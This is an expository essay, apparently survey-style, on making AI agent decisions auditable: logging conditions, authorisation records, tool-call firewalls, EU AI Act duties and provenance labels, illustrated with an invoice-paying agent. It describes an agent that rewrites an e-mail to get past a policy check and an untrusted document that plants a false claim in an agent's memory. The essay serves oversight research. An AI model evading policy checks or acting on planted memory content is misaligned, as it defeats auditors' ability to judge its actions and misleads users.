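# Auditability and Epistemic Labels for AI Agent Decisions

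## When an agent's decision counts as observable

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools, for example by searching a database, sending an e-mail or making a payment, whereas a chatbot only returns text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. The distinction is not sharp, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less a human intervenes or specifies the steps. An image classifier has little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has much more, much of which comes from the surrounding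 software that supplies memory, planning prompts and access to tools.

When people delegate work to an agent, someone will eventually want to know what it did, on what basis and under whose authority. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for others to reconstruct and judge its actions. Epistemic labels are a proposed addition to that evidence. They mark a claim or decision to show how the agent arrived at it, or how far others can rely on it.

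### A payment of 4,800 euros

Suppose a purchasing agent in a company's accounts department receives an invoice for 4,800 euros by e-mail. The agent finds the supplier in the company database, asks a second language model whether the invoice looks genuine, gets a yes, and pays.

The agent's choice to pay is a decision, as refusing to pay or passing the invoice to a human clerk would have been. A decision in this sense includes the claims the agent relied on. Here those are that the supplier is approved, that the invoice is genuine, and that the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier. The company's database supports the claim about approval. The claim that the invoice is genuine rests on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. The only evidence for the claim about the bank account is the e-mail itself. A copy of a real supplier's invoice with a fraudster's account number would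 pass the database look-up and might well pass the model's check too.

The trajectory is everything that happened in the run, including the text of the e-mail, the query, the second model's answer and the payment order. The decision record is the stored data about the one decision: its inputs, claims, authority, action and outcome. It also matters who holds these data. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer, who operates the agent and serves it to users, generally has access to all of its outputs, while a tool provider knows only the part that passed through its tool. In the invoice case, the bank has only the payment order, so it could not tell an investigator whether the agent had looked up the supplier.

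### Four notions that people run together

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an e-mail and sends it, and the recipient reports the next day that the message disclosed something it should not have. An investigator then wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper treats accountability as the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened and judging it. The paper holds that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, since a company may keep excellent records that nobody reads.

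Software engineers already use "observability" for tools that trace an agent's prompts, steps and tool calls on a dashboard. Nian and colleagues object that such tools can leave out approvals, the caller's identity or any protection against later editing, and so can show that something happened but not whether it was allowed. Below, the word has a stricter sense that comes from control theory.

In *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), transparency covers "what happened" in a system, explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did and what the result means to the user. A log line with an amount and a time is transparent in this sense, but it doesn't explain how or why the system made the decision.

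Nian and colleagues argue that even when software can stop a bad payment before it goes out, allowed actions still need a trace, and when a human overrides a block, someone should be able to find out who did so. Better models may also reduce the need for audits less than some people expect, because many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals. A model can work correctly while the supplier database is two years out of date. These arguments seem to us to support keeping records, but they do not establish that audits of agents work in practice. Nian and colleagues tested separate mechanisms with tools they built themselves, and they have not yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit.

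### The visibility principle and its versions

The demand that people be able to see what agents are doing often goes by the name of visibility. The usual starting point is Chan and colleagues, who define it as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They examine three kinds of measure:

- Agent identifiers show whether an AI agent, and which one, is involved in an interaction. The bank would learn that software had ordered the transfer.
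- Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so that the deployer could catch an odd payment on its way out.
- Activity logs keep a history for later inspection.

The paper assesses these measures without urging their immediate adoption, partly because they could harm privacy and concentrate power. The "why" in its definition refers to the purposes for which people use agents. Chan and colleagues expressly distinguish this from explainability, which concerns why an agent produced a particular output. Their principle was designed for regulators who want to know what is happening in an economy full of agents, and it does not by itself determine what the record of a single decision must establish.

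Kolt approaches visibility through the law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, and through the economics of the same relationship. An employer cannot watch everything an employee does, and the employee knows things the employer does not. Kolt proposes three principles for AI agents: inclusivity, liability and visibility. Inclusivity means agents should serve a wider range of interests than a single user's. Liability means the people who build, deploy or use unsafe agents should be held responsible for the harm. Visibility supports both by helping people find problems, intervene, and judge whether a rule is working.

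In some ways, agents should be easier to monitor than employees. Developers can make them keep detailed records automatically, read the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts, and run experiments on them that nobody could run on employees. But Kolt points to factors that make monitoring harder: agents work at great speed and scale, researchers understand the underlying models poorly, and outsiders learn little about how the leading companies design and test them. The written reasoning may also fail to reflect what the model actually did, which is the most serious problem for anyone hoping to infer an agent's motives from its log.

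Researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 and afterwards agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. It covers logs, protection against tampering and reconstruction after an incident. Two related principles cover matters that other writers include under visibility. Traceable identity concerns which agent acted and on whose behalf, and legibility requires that people can understand the agent's decision process as well as reconstruct it. The text describes its findings as exploratory.

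Practitioners divide these concepts differently again. A Thomson Reuters column on agents in legal work lists transparency, autonomy, reliability and visibility as four separate principles. Its "transparency" includes understanding how the agent decides, which Chan and colleagues would call explainability. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* notes that "transparency" has several meanings. Its own version starts with disclosing that AI is in use and extends to giving people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. So there is no standard visibility principle, and a company that says it follows one tells its customers little unless it also says which questions can be answered from its records.

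### Observable relative to a question

Control theory can make that precise. An engineer who runs a chemical reactor cannot measure everything inside it and has to infer the rest from a few instruments. The system's state is the full set of quantities that determine how it will develop, and its outputs are what the instruments measure. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (Kravaris, 2025) gives the standard definition, under which a system is observable if any two states that produce the same outputs over time must be the same state. Often that is more than anyone needs, and it is enough for the system to be functionally observable, meaning that equal outputs guarantee an equal value of one chosen quantity, whatever else remains unknown. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) extended this weaker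 condition from linear systems to nonlinear ones.

Speedometer readings alone are enough to work out how far a car has driven, but not where it is, because two cars that start in different towns can produce identical readings.

The same idea carries over to agents. Write *r* for a run, *R*(*r*) for the record that the run leaves, and *q*(*r*) for the true answer to some question *q* about the decision. The decision is observable relative to *q* if, for every two possible runs *r*₁ and *r*₂,

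*R*(*r*₁) = *R*(*r*₂) implies *q*(*r*₁) = *q*(*r*₂).

An agent's decision counts as observable when no two runs that differ in the answer leave the same record. Equivalently, some rule can return the right answer every time from the record alone. This is a working definition by analogy, and no standard for agents prescribes it. It replaces a vague demand for openness with a claim that one can try to refute by looking for two runs that leave the same record but differ in the answer.

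In the invoice example, if the record holds the e-mail, the database result, the second model's answer and the bank's confirmation, then the amount paid is observable, because any run that paid a different sum would have left a different confirmation. Whether the invoice was genuine is not observable, because a real invoice and a perfect forgery leave the same record, however carefully the company stores its files.

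A record can show what an agent paid without showing why. In one run, the agent paid only because the second model said yes. In another, the agent was going to pay once it found the supplier in the database, and the second model's answer made no difference. Both runs contain the same steps in the same order, so an auditor cannot tell from the record which reason applied.

Nian and colleagues describe two runs with the same structure. Their auditor can see that an agent queried customer records and then sent an e-mail. The record omits that the agent first tried to send a different e-mail, triggered a policy check, changed the content and got human approval on the second attempt. A clean run and an evasion of policy look the same in such a record. They allow a third verdict for such cases, that the record leaves the matter undecidable, without which an auditor would have to guess between "comply"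 and "violate".

Whether a decision is observable depends partly on which runs one counts as possible. If an employee can edit the record afterwards, a run that paid 48,000 euros may end up with the same record as a run that paid 4,800, and then even the sum is no longer observable from that record. Unrecorded influences cause a similar problem. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) deals with systems that have unknown inputs, which can change the state while every measured output stays at zero. For the purchasing agent, the counterpart might be an unannounced update to the second model that changes how strictly it judges invoices but does not appear in the company's files. A fuller record would help with that, and in this framework it can never make an observable decision unobservable, because runs that already left different records will still do so.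 However, it takes more storage and can reduce the privacy of the people whose data it holds.

### Marks on what the agent believed

Under this definition, a decision is either observable or not. Most of what an accounts department wants to know about an invoice is a matter of degree, which epistemic labels can express. A provenance label records where a claim came from and through which steps, such as "company database", "second model" or "e-mail only". A confidence label gives a probability, or a word for one, that a claim or decision is right, such as 90 per cent for the claim that the invoice is genuine. Neither label makes the forgery detectable, but provenance labels in the record let the accounts department see what the agent relied on for the bank account and how weak that evidence was.

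Intelligence services have graded information in this way for decades. The *Admiralty Scale*, also called the NATO system, gives every report a letter for the reliability of its source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Analysts use F or 6 when they cannot judge reliability or credibility, so they don't have to give a low grade just because they lack information. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, explains that the letter reflects the source's history and the number reflects the specific report. A report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits what else is known, but lacks independent confirmation. The two grades are separate because reliable sources sometimes pass on false information and unreliable ones are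 sometimes right.

Confidence labels have a precedent in climate science. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common language for describing uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In that assessment, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 per cent, "very likely" 90 to 100, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66. The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. A separate scale rates confidence by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. If a purchasing agent used the probability scale to label an invoice "likely genuine", it would be reporting a chance of up to about one in three that the invoice was not genuine.

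## What the record of a decision must contain

A label such as "e-mail only" helps an investigator only if the record also shows which payment relied on that e-mail, who allowed the payment and where the money went. Nian and colleagues work out what a record needs from the verdict an audit should reach. The verdict should identify the action, its context and who was responsible, and state whether the action complied with a given rule and how the evidence is protected against later editing. Each of these five parts places a different requirement on the record.

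### Five conditions

| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | Share of rules that the record suffices to decide |
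| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | A level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digital signatures) |

Action recoverability needs two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can list every action and still be nearly useless. Suppose the purchasing agent's relevant calls were the database query, the request to the second model and the payment. A log that lists all three has full coverage. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct a call (tool, time, arguments and result) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, its fidelity is one half. The auditor can then tell that the agent made a payment at 14:02, but not to whom or for how much.

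Lifecycle coverage concerns phases of the run, such as waiting for approval or retrying after a refusal. Nian and colleagues also measure the total length of the missing phases, because a single missing phase could contain one step or a thousand. If the record contains no approval phase, the measure does not show whether nobody asked for approval or the software failed to log it. This problem remains open, though markers at the start and end of every phase might solve it.

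Responsibility usually runs along a chain. In the invoice case, it might run from the payment service to the purchasing agent and then to the clerk who gave the agent its task. If the payment log shows only a service account that several agents share, an auditor cannot tell from it which agent requested the payment, and so cannot trace the payment to the clerk.

Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, because an approval in the log proves little if an employee could have added it after a fraud was discovered. At level 1, people can add entries but not change or delete them. At level 2, each entry is also linked to the previous one by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. At level 3, outsiders can use signatures to check the record without trusting the company's system.

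A run counts as auditable when every measure reaches a threshold set by the operator. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a company could set very low ones and call its agent auditable. They also argue only informally that five conditions are enough. For instance, they place timeliness under policy checkability and treat privacy as a limit on how evidence may be collected.

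### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Take the rule that payments to a new account need prior approval. To apply it, an auditor needs to know which account the agent paid, whether that account was new at the time, whether someone approved this payment, and whether the approval came first. Write *F* for the set of fields a rule needs and *F*′ for the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the relevant steps in the record. Nian and colleagues count the rule as decidable only if

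*F* ⊆ *F*′.

If even one member of *F* appears nowhere in those steps, the verdict is "undecidable".

The company may log ten thousand events a day, including the amount, account, time and approver of every payment. But if the log has no field for whether the account was new at the time, an auditor can't tell from it whether any of those payments followed the rule. Looking the account up afterwards may mislead the auditor, because the supplier database may have listed it as known ever since the agent paid it.

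The proof follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep. Its practical value is in showing that someone has to go through the company's rules and collect the fields they require before anything goes wrong, because no later analysis can restore a field that nobody captured.

The result is slightly too strong for this rule. If the log shows that a manager approved the payment beforehand, the payment complied whether or not the account was new, so the missing field matters only for payments without that approval. Among those, a payment to a supplier of ten years and a payment to a fraudster's new account leave the same record, although only the first complied. Compliance is therefore not observable, in the previous section's sense, for these payments, which are also the ones an auditor most wants to judge.

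The scheme covers only rules that a machine can check from fields. A rule against the agent disclosing information that could identify a customer requires judgement about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

### Why one log line is not enough

Many systems would record the payment in one line, perhaps "14:02, invoice 4,800 EUR, approved". Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, objects that such a line can stand for several different events. AIREP is an experimental protocol, that is, a set of rules for the format and checking of records. It divides the evidence into four types:

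- A decision record holds a ruling, for example to release or block the payment or to pass it to a human, with the input and the stated basis for the ruling. Abak means the ruling of the software that governs the agent, which is narrower than the agent's own choice to pay.
- A control record shows that one side dispatched the resulting instruction, that the other side received it, or that delivery failed.
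- An execution record contains the executor's report that it carried out the action, failed, or suppressed it.
- An effect record describes what someone observed afterwards, such as a debit on the bank statement, and states whether the observer was independent of the executor.

Abak forbids inferring a later stage from an earlier one. A ruling to release a payment does not establish that the payment service received the instruction, receipt does not establish that the service acted on it, and a report of execution does not establish that the money reached the supplier. If the bank rejects the transfer, the entry "approved" is still true even though the supplier has not been paid. An observed effect also does not establish that the decision was right, because the agent may have sent the money to a fraudster's account.

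Separate records also allow a comparison that a single line cannot support. The control record carries a hash of the action that someone authorised, and the execution record carries a hash of the action that the executor reports. An auditor checks whether

*D*(authorised) = *D*(executed).

Suppose a manager approves a payment of 4,800 euros to the account on file, and the agent then rereads the e-mail and substitutes the account number it finds there. The amount and the supplier's name stay the same, but the authorised hash and the executor's hash differ if the software hashes the account number. Matching hashes show only that the two reports agree, since a dishonest executor could copy the authorised hash into its own report.

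Abak distinguishes missing evidence from evidence of failure. If the sender recorded sending an instruction but the receiver recorded nothing, the comparison software returns "missing", because the lack of a record does not prove that the instruction was lost. The software returns separate results for checks that could not run and for inconclusive evidence. These results refine the single "undecidable" result used by Nian and colleagues, so an investigator knows whether to look for another document or resolve a contradiction.

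The tests so far concern correctness. In one, Abak mapped eleven invented scenarios for Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, onto 31 AIREP records. The scenarios included an instruction that nobody executed and an executed action that differed from the authorised one. Abak has not measured speed, storage, or whether human auditors find the records easy to use.

### Recording the authorisation and leaving out the reasoning

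*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) focuses on the moment before an action, placing a compulsory checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint first rewrites each request in a standard form, so requests that differ only in field order count as the same action. It then permits the action, denies it or defers it to a human. The tool refuses any request without the checkpoint's signed permit. If the checkpoint fails, the action does not go ahead.

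The record describes the ruling and its context. In Fatmi's worked example, an agent wants to send an email, and the record holds hashes of the request and the system state, the policy version, the ruling (defer), the time and a link to the previous record. AIREP does not require the exact policy version, so an auditor working from its records may be unable to apply the rules that were in force at the time. With Faramesh, the same request under the same policy and state always yields the same ruling. After a fraud, a company could rerun the fraudulent payment request under a stricter policy to see whether the new rule would have stopped it. To do this, it would need to keep copies of the old policies and states, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate a lost one.

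Fatmi deliberately excludes the agent's reasoning and the correctness of its intentions, arguing that judging them would make the checkpoint unpredictable. This does not affect the rule about new accounts, which does not mention reasons, but it seriously limits a fraud investigation. If a forged invoice satisfies every rule, the authorisation record is flawless and does not show that the agent took the account number from an e-mail.

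On a single workstation, the checkpoint took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per ruling, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly got past it. Fatmi also measured coverage, defined so that 1 means no action ran without a valid permit, and got 0.9993 even with the bypass attempts switched off. That result is harder to reconcile with the claim that no action can bypass the checkpoint. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced on purpose.

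Together, the three proposals suggest that the company's record of its payment should contain the e-mail, the database result, the second model's answer and the exact request to pay. It should also contain the rules in force and the facts those rules depend on, including whether the account was new, followed by the approval with its author and time, the instruction as the payment service received it, and the bank's confirmation. None of the proposals requires the company to record which inputs the agent relied on for each claim, or how sure the agent was. Nian and colleagues, for example, count only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect, so a record can meet all five of their conditions without any epistemic labels.

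### Evidence from a code scan and a firewall

To find out how far current agents are from this standard, Nian and colleagues used a program to search the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. A system that accepts unchecked input probably doesn't keep trustworthy records either, but this is an inference, because the scan looked for security flaws and did not measure whether any of the six projects could pass an audit.

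The count of 617 findings also needs caution, because only 134 were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions wide powers by design. That result does not apply directly to the six projects, but it shows how far a raw count can overstate the number of real flaws.

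The evidence on delay comes from Aegis, a firewall that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 intercepted calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, because a language model often takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

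Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 false alarms daily. The records cover only the immediate executor and its session, so they would not identify a clerk who had set the task two agents earlier.

These figures make it plausible that writing good records at the moment of action is practical for a company. But they come from the group's own tools and small test sets, and storing the records and paying people to read them would add costs beyond the delay.

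### Objections to keeping so much

Nian and colleagues answer four objections, with uneven success. They respond to the claim that observability dashboards are enough by pointing to the gaps mentioned earlier. Those gaps are real, but a vendor could fill them. The dispute is therefore about what the record contains, and it matters little what the product is called.

Blocking bad actions and examining them later hardly compete, since Aegis does both in one step, though some consider blocking more important. Nian and colleagues could have gone further, because the undecidability result applies to blocking as well. A firewall cannot enforce a rule about new accounts without a field showing whether an account is new. The company needs that field for both blocking and later examination, and storing it takes little extra work once the firewall has it.

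They are only partly convincing when they reject the view that audits will matter less as models become better aligned, meaning better at pursuing what their makers and users intend. They say that even a perfectly aligned model cannot be audited if the system around it keeps poor records. This is true by definition, and it doesn't show how much anyone would still need the audit. Their earlier point about failures outside the model is stronger, because no improvement to the model can remove those failures.

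Nian and colleagues' weakest reply is to the objection that full records are expensive and intrusive. They cite the 8.3-millisecond delay, which has no bearing on privacy, and recommend selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. Selective recording and redaction remove fields, and they found that one missing field can make a rule undecidable. Hashes give personal data limited protection. Abak warns that anyone can recover guessable content by hashing likely values until one matches, and an invoice amount is easy to guess. Nian and colleagues admit that they have not established which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit. Until someone does, a company has to decide rule by rule which personal data an audit justifies keeping.

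### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties to create and retain logs, give explanations and apply labels. Most of the record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so these duties probably would not apply to the purchasing agent.

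The duties have not yet begun for the systems that do fall under them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

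| Article | Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control, for at least six months in the 2024 text | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| 86 | Deployers must explain certain individual decisions to the people affected | Formally applies, probably with little effect yet |
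| 50(1) | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text | Applies since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 to systems already on the market before August |

If a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects a person, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's rules for determining which systems are high-risk. The amendment also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. It therefore seems unlikely that many people can use the right before December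 2027.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order the operators it supervises to keep data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order could preserve an agent's logs in a particular case, but this power does not create a general duty to keep them.

Article 50 already affects agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and for whom they act. If the purchasing agent writes to a clerk at the supplier, it should therefore identify itself as an AI and name the company it acts for. The duty does not cover exchanges between machines that no person is meant to see, so the agent need not tell the bank that software ordered the transfer.

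Before the guidelines appeared, people disagreed about whether an agent's actions also need a machine-readable mark. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that they probably do, because the Act requires providers to mark "outputs" and its definition of an AI system includes decisions that influence physical or virtual environments as outputs. Many actions also take the form of text, and for a web request the mark could be a single added line. Chan was mainly concerned that people might mistake agents' likes and shares of political posts for human opinion.

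The Commission concluded the opposite in July 2026. In its view, web requests and browser actions that people do not directly perceive are not synthetic content, and neither are an agent's intermediate reasoning steps. This fits the article's focus on audio, images, video and text, but it handles Chan's example poorly, because people see the number of likes even if they never see the request behind each one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could still decide otherwise. Chan also acknowledged that anyone can delete such a mark, and that it will become less informative as more online activity comes from AI.

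None of these articles requires a confidence or provenance label on an individual decision. Article 12 covers event logging, and a deployer could give the explanation under Article 86 without stating a probability or tracing each claim to its source. The marks under Article 50(2) show only that a piece of content came from an AI system, and the European Commission adds that providers need not keep a full provenance chain even for that content. Elsewhere in the Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare the system's overall accuracy, but that would not show the accounts department how far to trust the account number on one invoice.

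## Labels for where a claim came from

A provenance label can show the accounts department that the account number on the invoice came only from an e-mail. The label is hard to keep accurate once the agent has summarised the e-mail, asked another model about it and built further claims on the result.

### The W3C vocabulary and what it leaves out

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such histories years before anyone built agents on language models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic notions:

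- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a database row or an idea.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a database query does.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People, organisations and software can all be agents, so the word is much broader here than "AI agent".

In the invoice case, the e-mail and the payment order are entities. Drafting the order is an activity that used the e-mail and generated the order. The purchasing agent carried out this activity on behalf of a clerk. Derivation matters most for a provenance label. It holds when an activity transforms one entity into another or uses one to build another. The account number in the order derives from the number in the e-mail.

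An output does not necessarily derive from everything used to produce it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Likewise, the purchasing agent may have opened last month's invoice and taken nothing from it. PROV has no test for whether an output derives from a given input, and leaves derivation to be determined "by unspecified means".

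The vocabulary also has no word for support, the relation between a claim and a source whose content backs it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and distinguishes nine relations. Seven have at least a weak counterpart in PROV, but support and contradiction, which depend on comparing contents, have none. If the purchasing agent copies the account number from the e-mail and swaps two digits, the number in the order still derives from the e-mail, although the e-mail contradicts it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents because earlier extensions predate them.

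Wang and colleagues also ask how each link got into the record. The software running the agent can log a link as it happens, a person or a model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it, for instance by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest, since a model can cite a passage that does not support its claim or did not influence it. A log can show that the purchasing agent queried the supplier database, but not that the result justified the payment, which is a judgement about content. A single record therefore mixes links of very different reliability, so an auditor needs to know how each one arose.

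### Nine roles and a ban on promotion

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses agents that keep a memory between sessions. In its opening example, an agent reads an untrusted document containing a planted statement that the user likes to share data publicly. When the agent later condenses its memory, it adds the statement to the user's profile. In a later session, the agent tells the user that they asked for the data to be public. By then, nothing in the profile shows that the statement came from an untrusted document.

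To prevent this, every stored claim has one of nine roles, in three groups. The examples here apply them to the accounts department.

| Group | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event | The mail server received an e-mail at 13:58 |
| Grounded | Attributed report | The supplier, writing from a verified address, states a new account number |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation | The lines of the invoice add up to 4,800 euros |
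| Derived | Memory interpretation | This supplier usually sends invoices early in the month |
| Derived | Recorded belief | The company regards this supplier as reliable |
| Unverified | Model prior | Firms of this kind usually bank locally |
| Unverified | Unverified retrieval | A web page gives an account number for the supplier |
| Unverified | Probabilistic interpretation | The invoice is probably genuine |
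| Unverified | Hypothesis | The supplier may have changed banks |

The software adds a new claim to the grounded group only after checking its origin. For an observed event, it verifies the device, the time and the route the data took. For an attributed report, it verifies the author and the channel. Even a perfectly authenticated message can ground only an attributed report. A signature on the supplier's e-mail would show who sent the account number, but the number could still be wrong.

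When the agent builds a new claim from old ones, the old claims stay in the record unchanged and the new claim gets its own role. Write *D* for the set of claims that the new one draws on. The rule against promotion is then:

if any claim in *D* is unverified, the new claim cannot be an observed event or an attributed report.

A claim derived from any unverified claim is itself unverified, however many grounded claims also support it. In the opening example, the planted statement starts as an unverified retrieval, so summarising it, even repeatedly, cannot turn it into something the user said.

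The ban protects only the grounded group. The operator's policy determines whether a hypothesis may feed into a recorded belief, and a careless policy could let a guess be treated as a company position. Even then, derived claims keep their links to everything they drew on, so an auditor who follows the links will find the guess.

### When several records have one source

An agent's memory may hold the supplier's e-mail, a summary of that e-mail and a note based on the summary. All three give the same account number, and a program that counts records would find three confirmations. He and Yu count original sources instead. Write *R*(*u*) for the set of accepted original sources at which the chains behind claim *u* end. Two claims *u* and *v* are independent only if

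*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

Each claim needs at least one accepted source, and the two claims cannot share any. The summary and the note both trace back to the e-mail, so all three count as one source.

The same chains help when a source turns out to be bad. If the company discovers that the e-mail was forged, every claim that depends on it loses its support unless another complete chain still supports the claim. An account number that also appears in a signed contract would still be supported.

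The test can only use chains that the system has recorded. A fraudster could send the e-mail and set up a website that lists the same account number. The record would show two unrelated original sources, and the software would treat them as independent unless the company's policy excluded the website as a source. He and Yu list this kind of staged agreement among the attacks they want to stop. Their definition stops it when the copying happened inside the system or left a trace there.

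He and Yu tried the scheme on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, the agent was about to make a claim that it should have withheld or qualified, and in the other five the claim was well supported. They compared three rules for releasing claims. A rule with no typing released all 19 unsafe claims, and a rule that looked only at source tags released 18. Typed checking blocked 17 and replaced the other two, where the records conflicted, with a notice of the conflict. All three rules released the five supported claims.

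This test covers the rules and the code that implements them. No language model took part, and the software received each claim in structured form, so it never had to find claims in ordinary prose. Each case also listed its original sources, so the software did not have to trace long chains. The origin checks for grounded roles have not yet been implemented. Source tags did poorly partly because of the cases chosen. More than half of the unsafe ones depend on information that a source tag does not record, such as expiry, access rights or later corrections. A harder test would have to be built from scratch, since Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates a complete provenance chain.

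### A guess that returns as an observation

The purchasing agent reaches both the supplier database and the second language model through tools. Common agent software adds every tool result to the conversation in the same way, giving a database row and a model's opinion the same standing. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this effect semantic laundering. A weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as an observation, although no step added evidence. In their account, a step adds evidence only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule of inference whose correctness someone has established externally. The term differs from "hallucination" because a laundered guess may well be right, even though nothing in its history justifies treating it as an observation.

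Their remedy is to give every tool a class:

- An observer returns the state of something outside the agent, as a database query or a sensor does.
- A computation transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting them.
- A generator produces new statements, as a language model does.

Results from observers and computations can count as observations, but results from generators cannot, whichever interface delivers them. Kim (2026), in *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents*, sorts claims by whether the agent accepted them through tool observation, human judgement, or retrieval of material that passes a threshold. That scheme would also need to distinguish between classes of tool, because otherwise the second model's answer could be labelled a tool observation.

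Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that agents built in the usual way inevitably license their own claims. The argument needs three assumptions:

1. The system treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as statements of one type, which it can use interchangeably.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool does.
3. It gives each statement a status, such as "assert", "assert conditionally" or "refuse", and statements from language models can influence that status.

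Suppose the agent's own model generates *p*₁, that the invoice is genuine. The agent passes *p*₁ to the second model, which returns *p*₂, that the invoice looks genuine. *p*₂ counts as an observation under the second assumption and can raise the status of *p*₁ under the third. One model-generated statement has thus helped certify another of the same type, which Romanchuk and Bondar regard as circular. A better second model would not remove the circularity, because none of the assumptions depends on the model's quality.

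Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim of inevitability to systems that meet the assumptions. A company can avoid this result by dropping the second assumption, which is the purpose of tool classes. The paper illustrates the pattern with sample code and does not measure how common it is in deployed agents.

The inference from "same type" to "circular" is also doubtful. Two accountants who check each other's work exchange statements of the same type, but the second signature still adds evidence if the second accountant examined the invoice and tends to make different mistakes. The reasoning would be circular if *p*₂ rested only on *p*₁, for instance because the second model agreed with whatever the agent told it.

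### Whether a track record makes a model's answer evidence

People rely on fallible judgements all the time when they know how often those judgements are right. W3C makes the same point about provenance in general, noting that a scientist's established track record may make a claim more believable. Suppose the accounts department has tested the second model on old invoices whose status it knows. The model approved 98 per cent of the genuine invoices and 10 per cent of the forged ones. If one incoming invoice in a hundred is forged, the chance that an approved invoice is forged is

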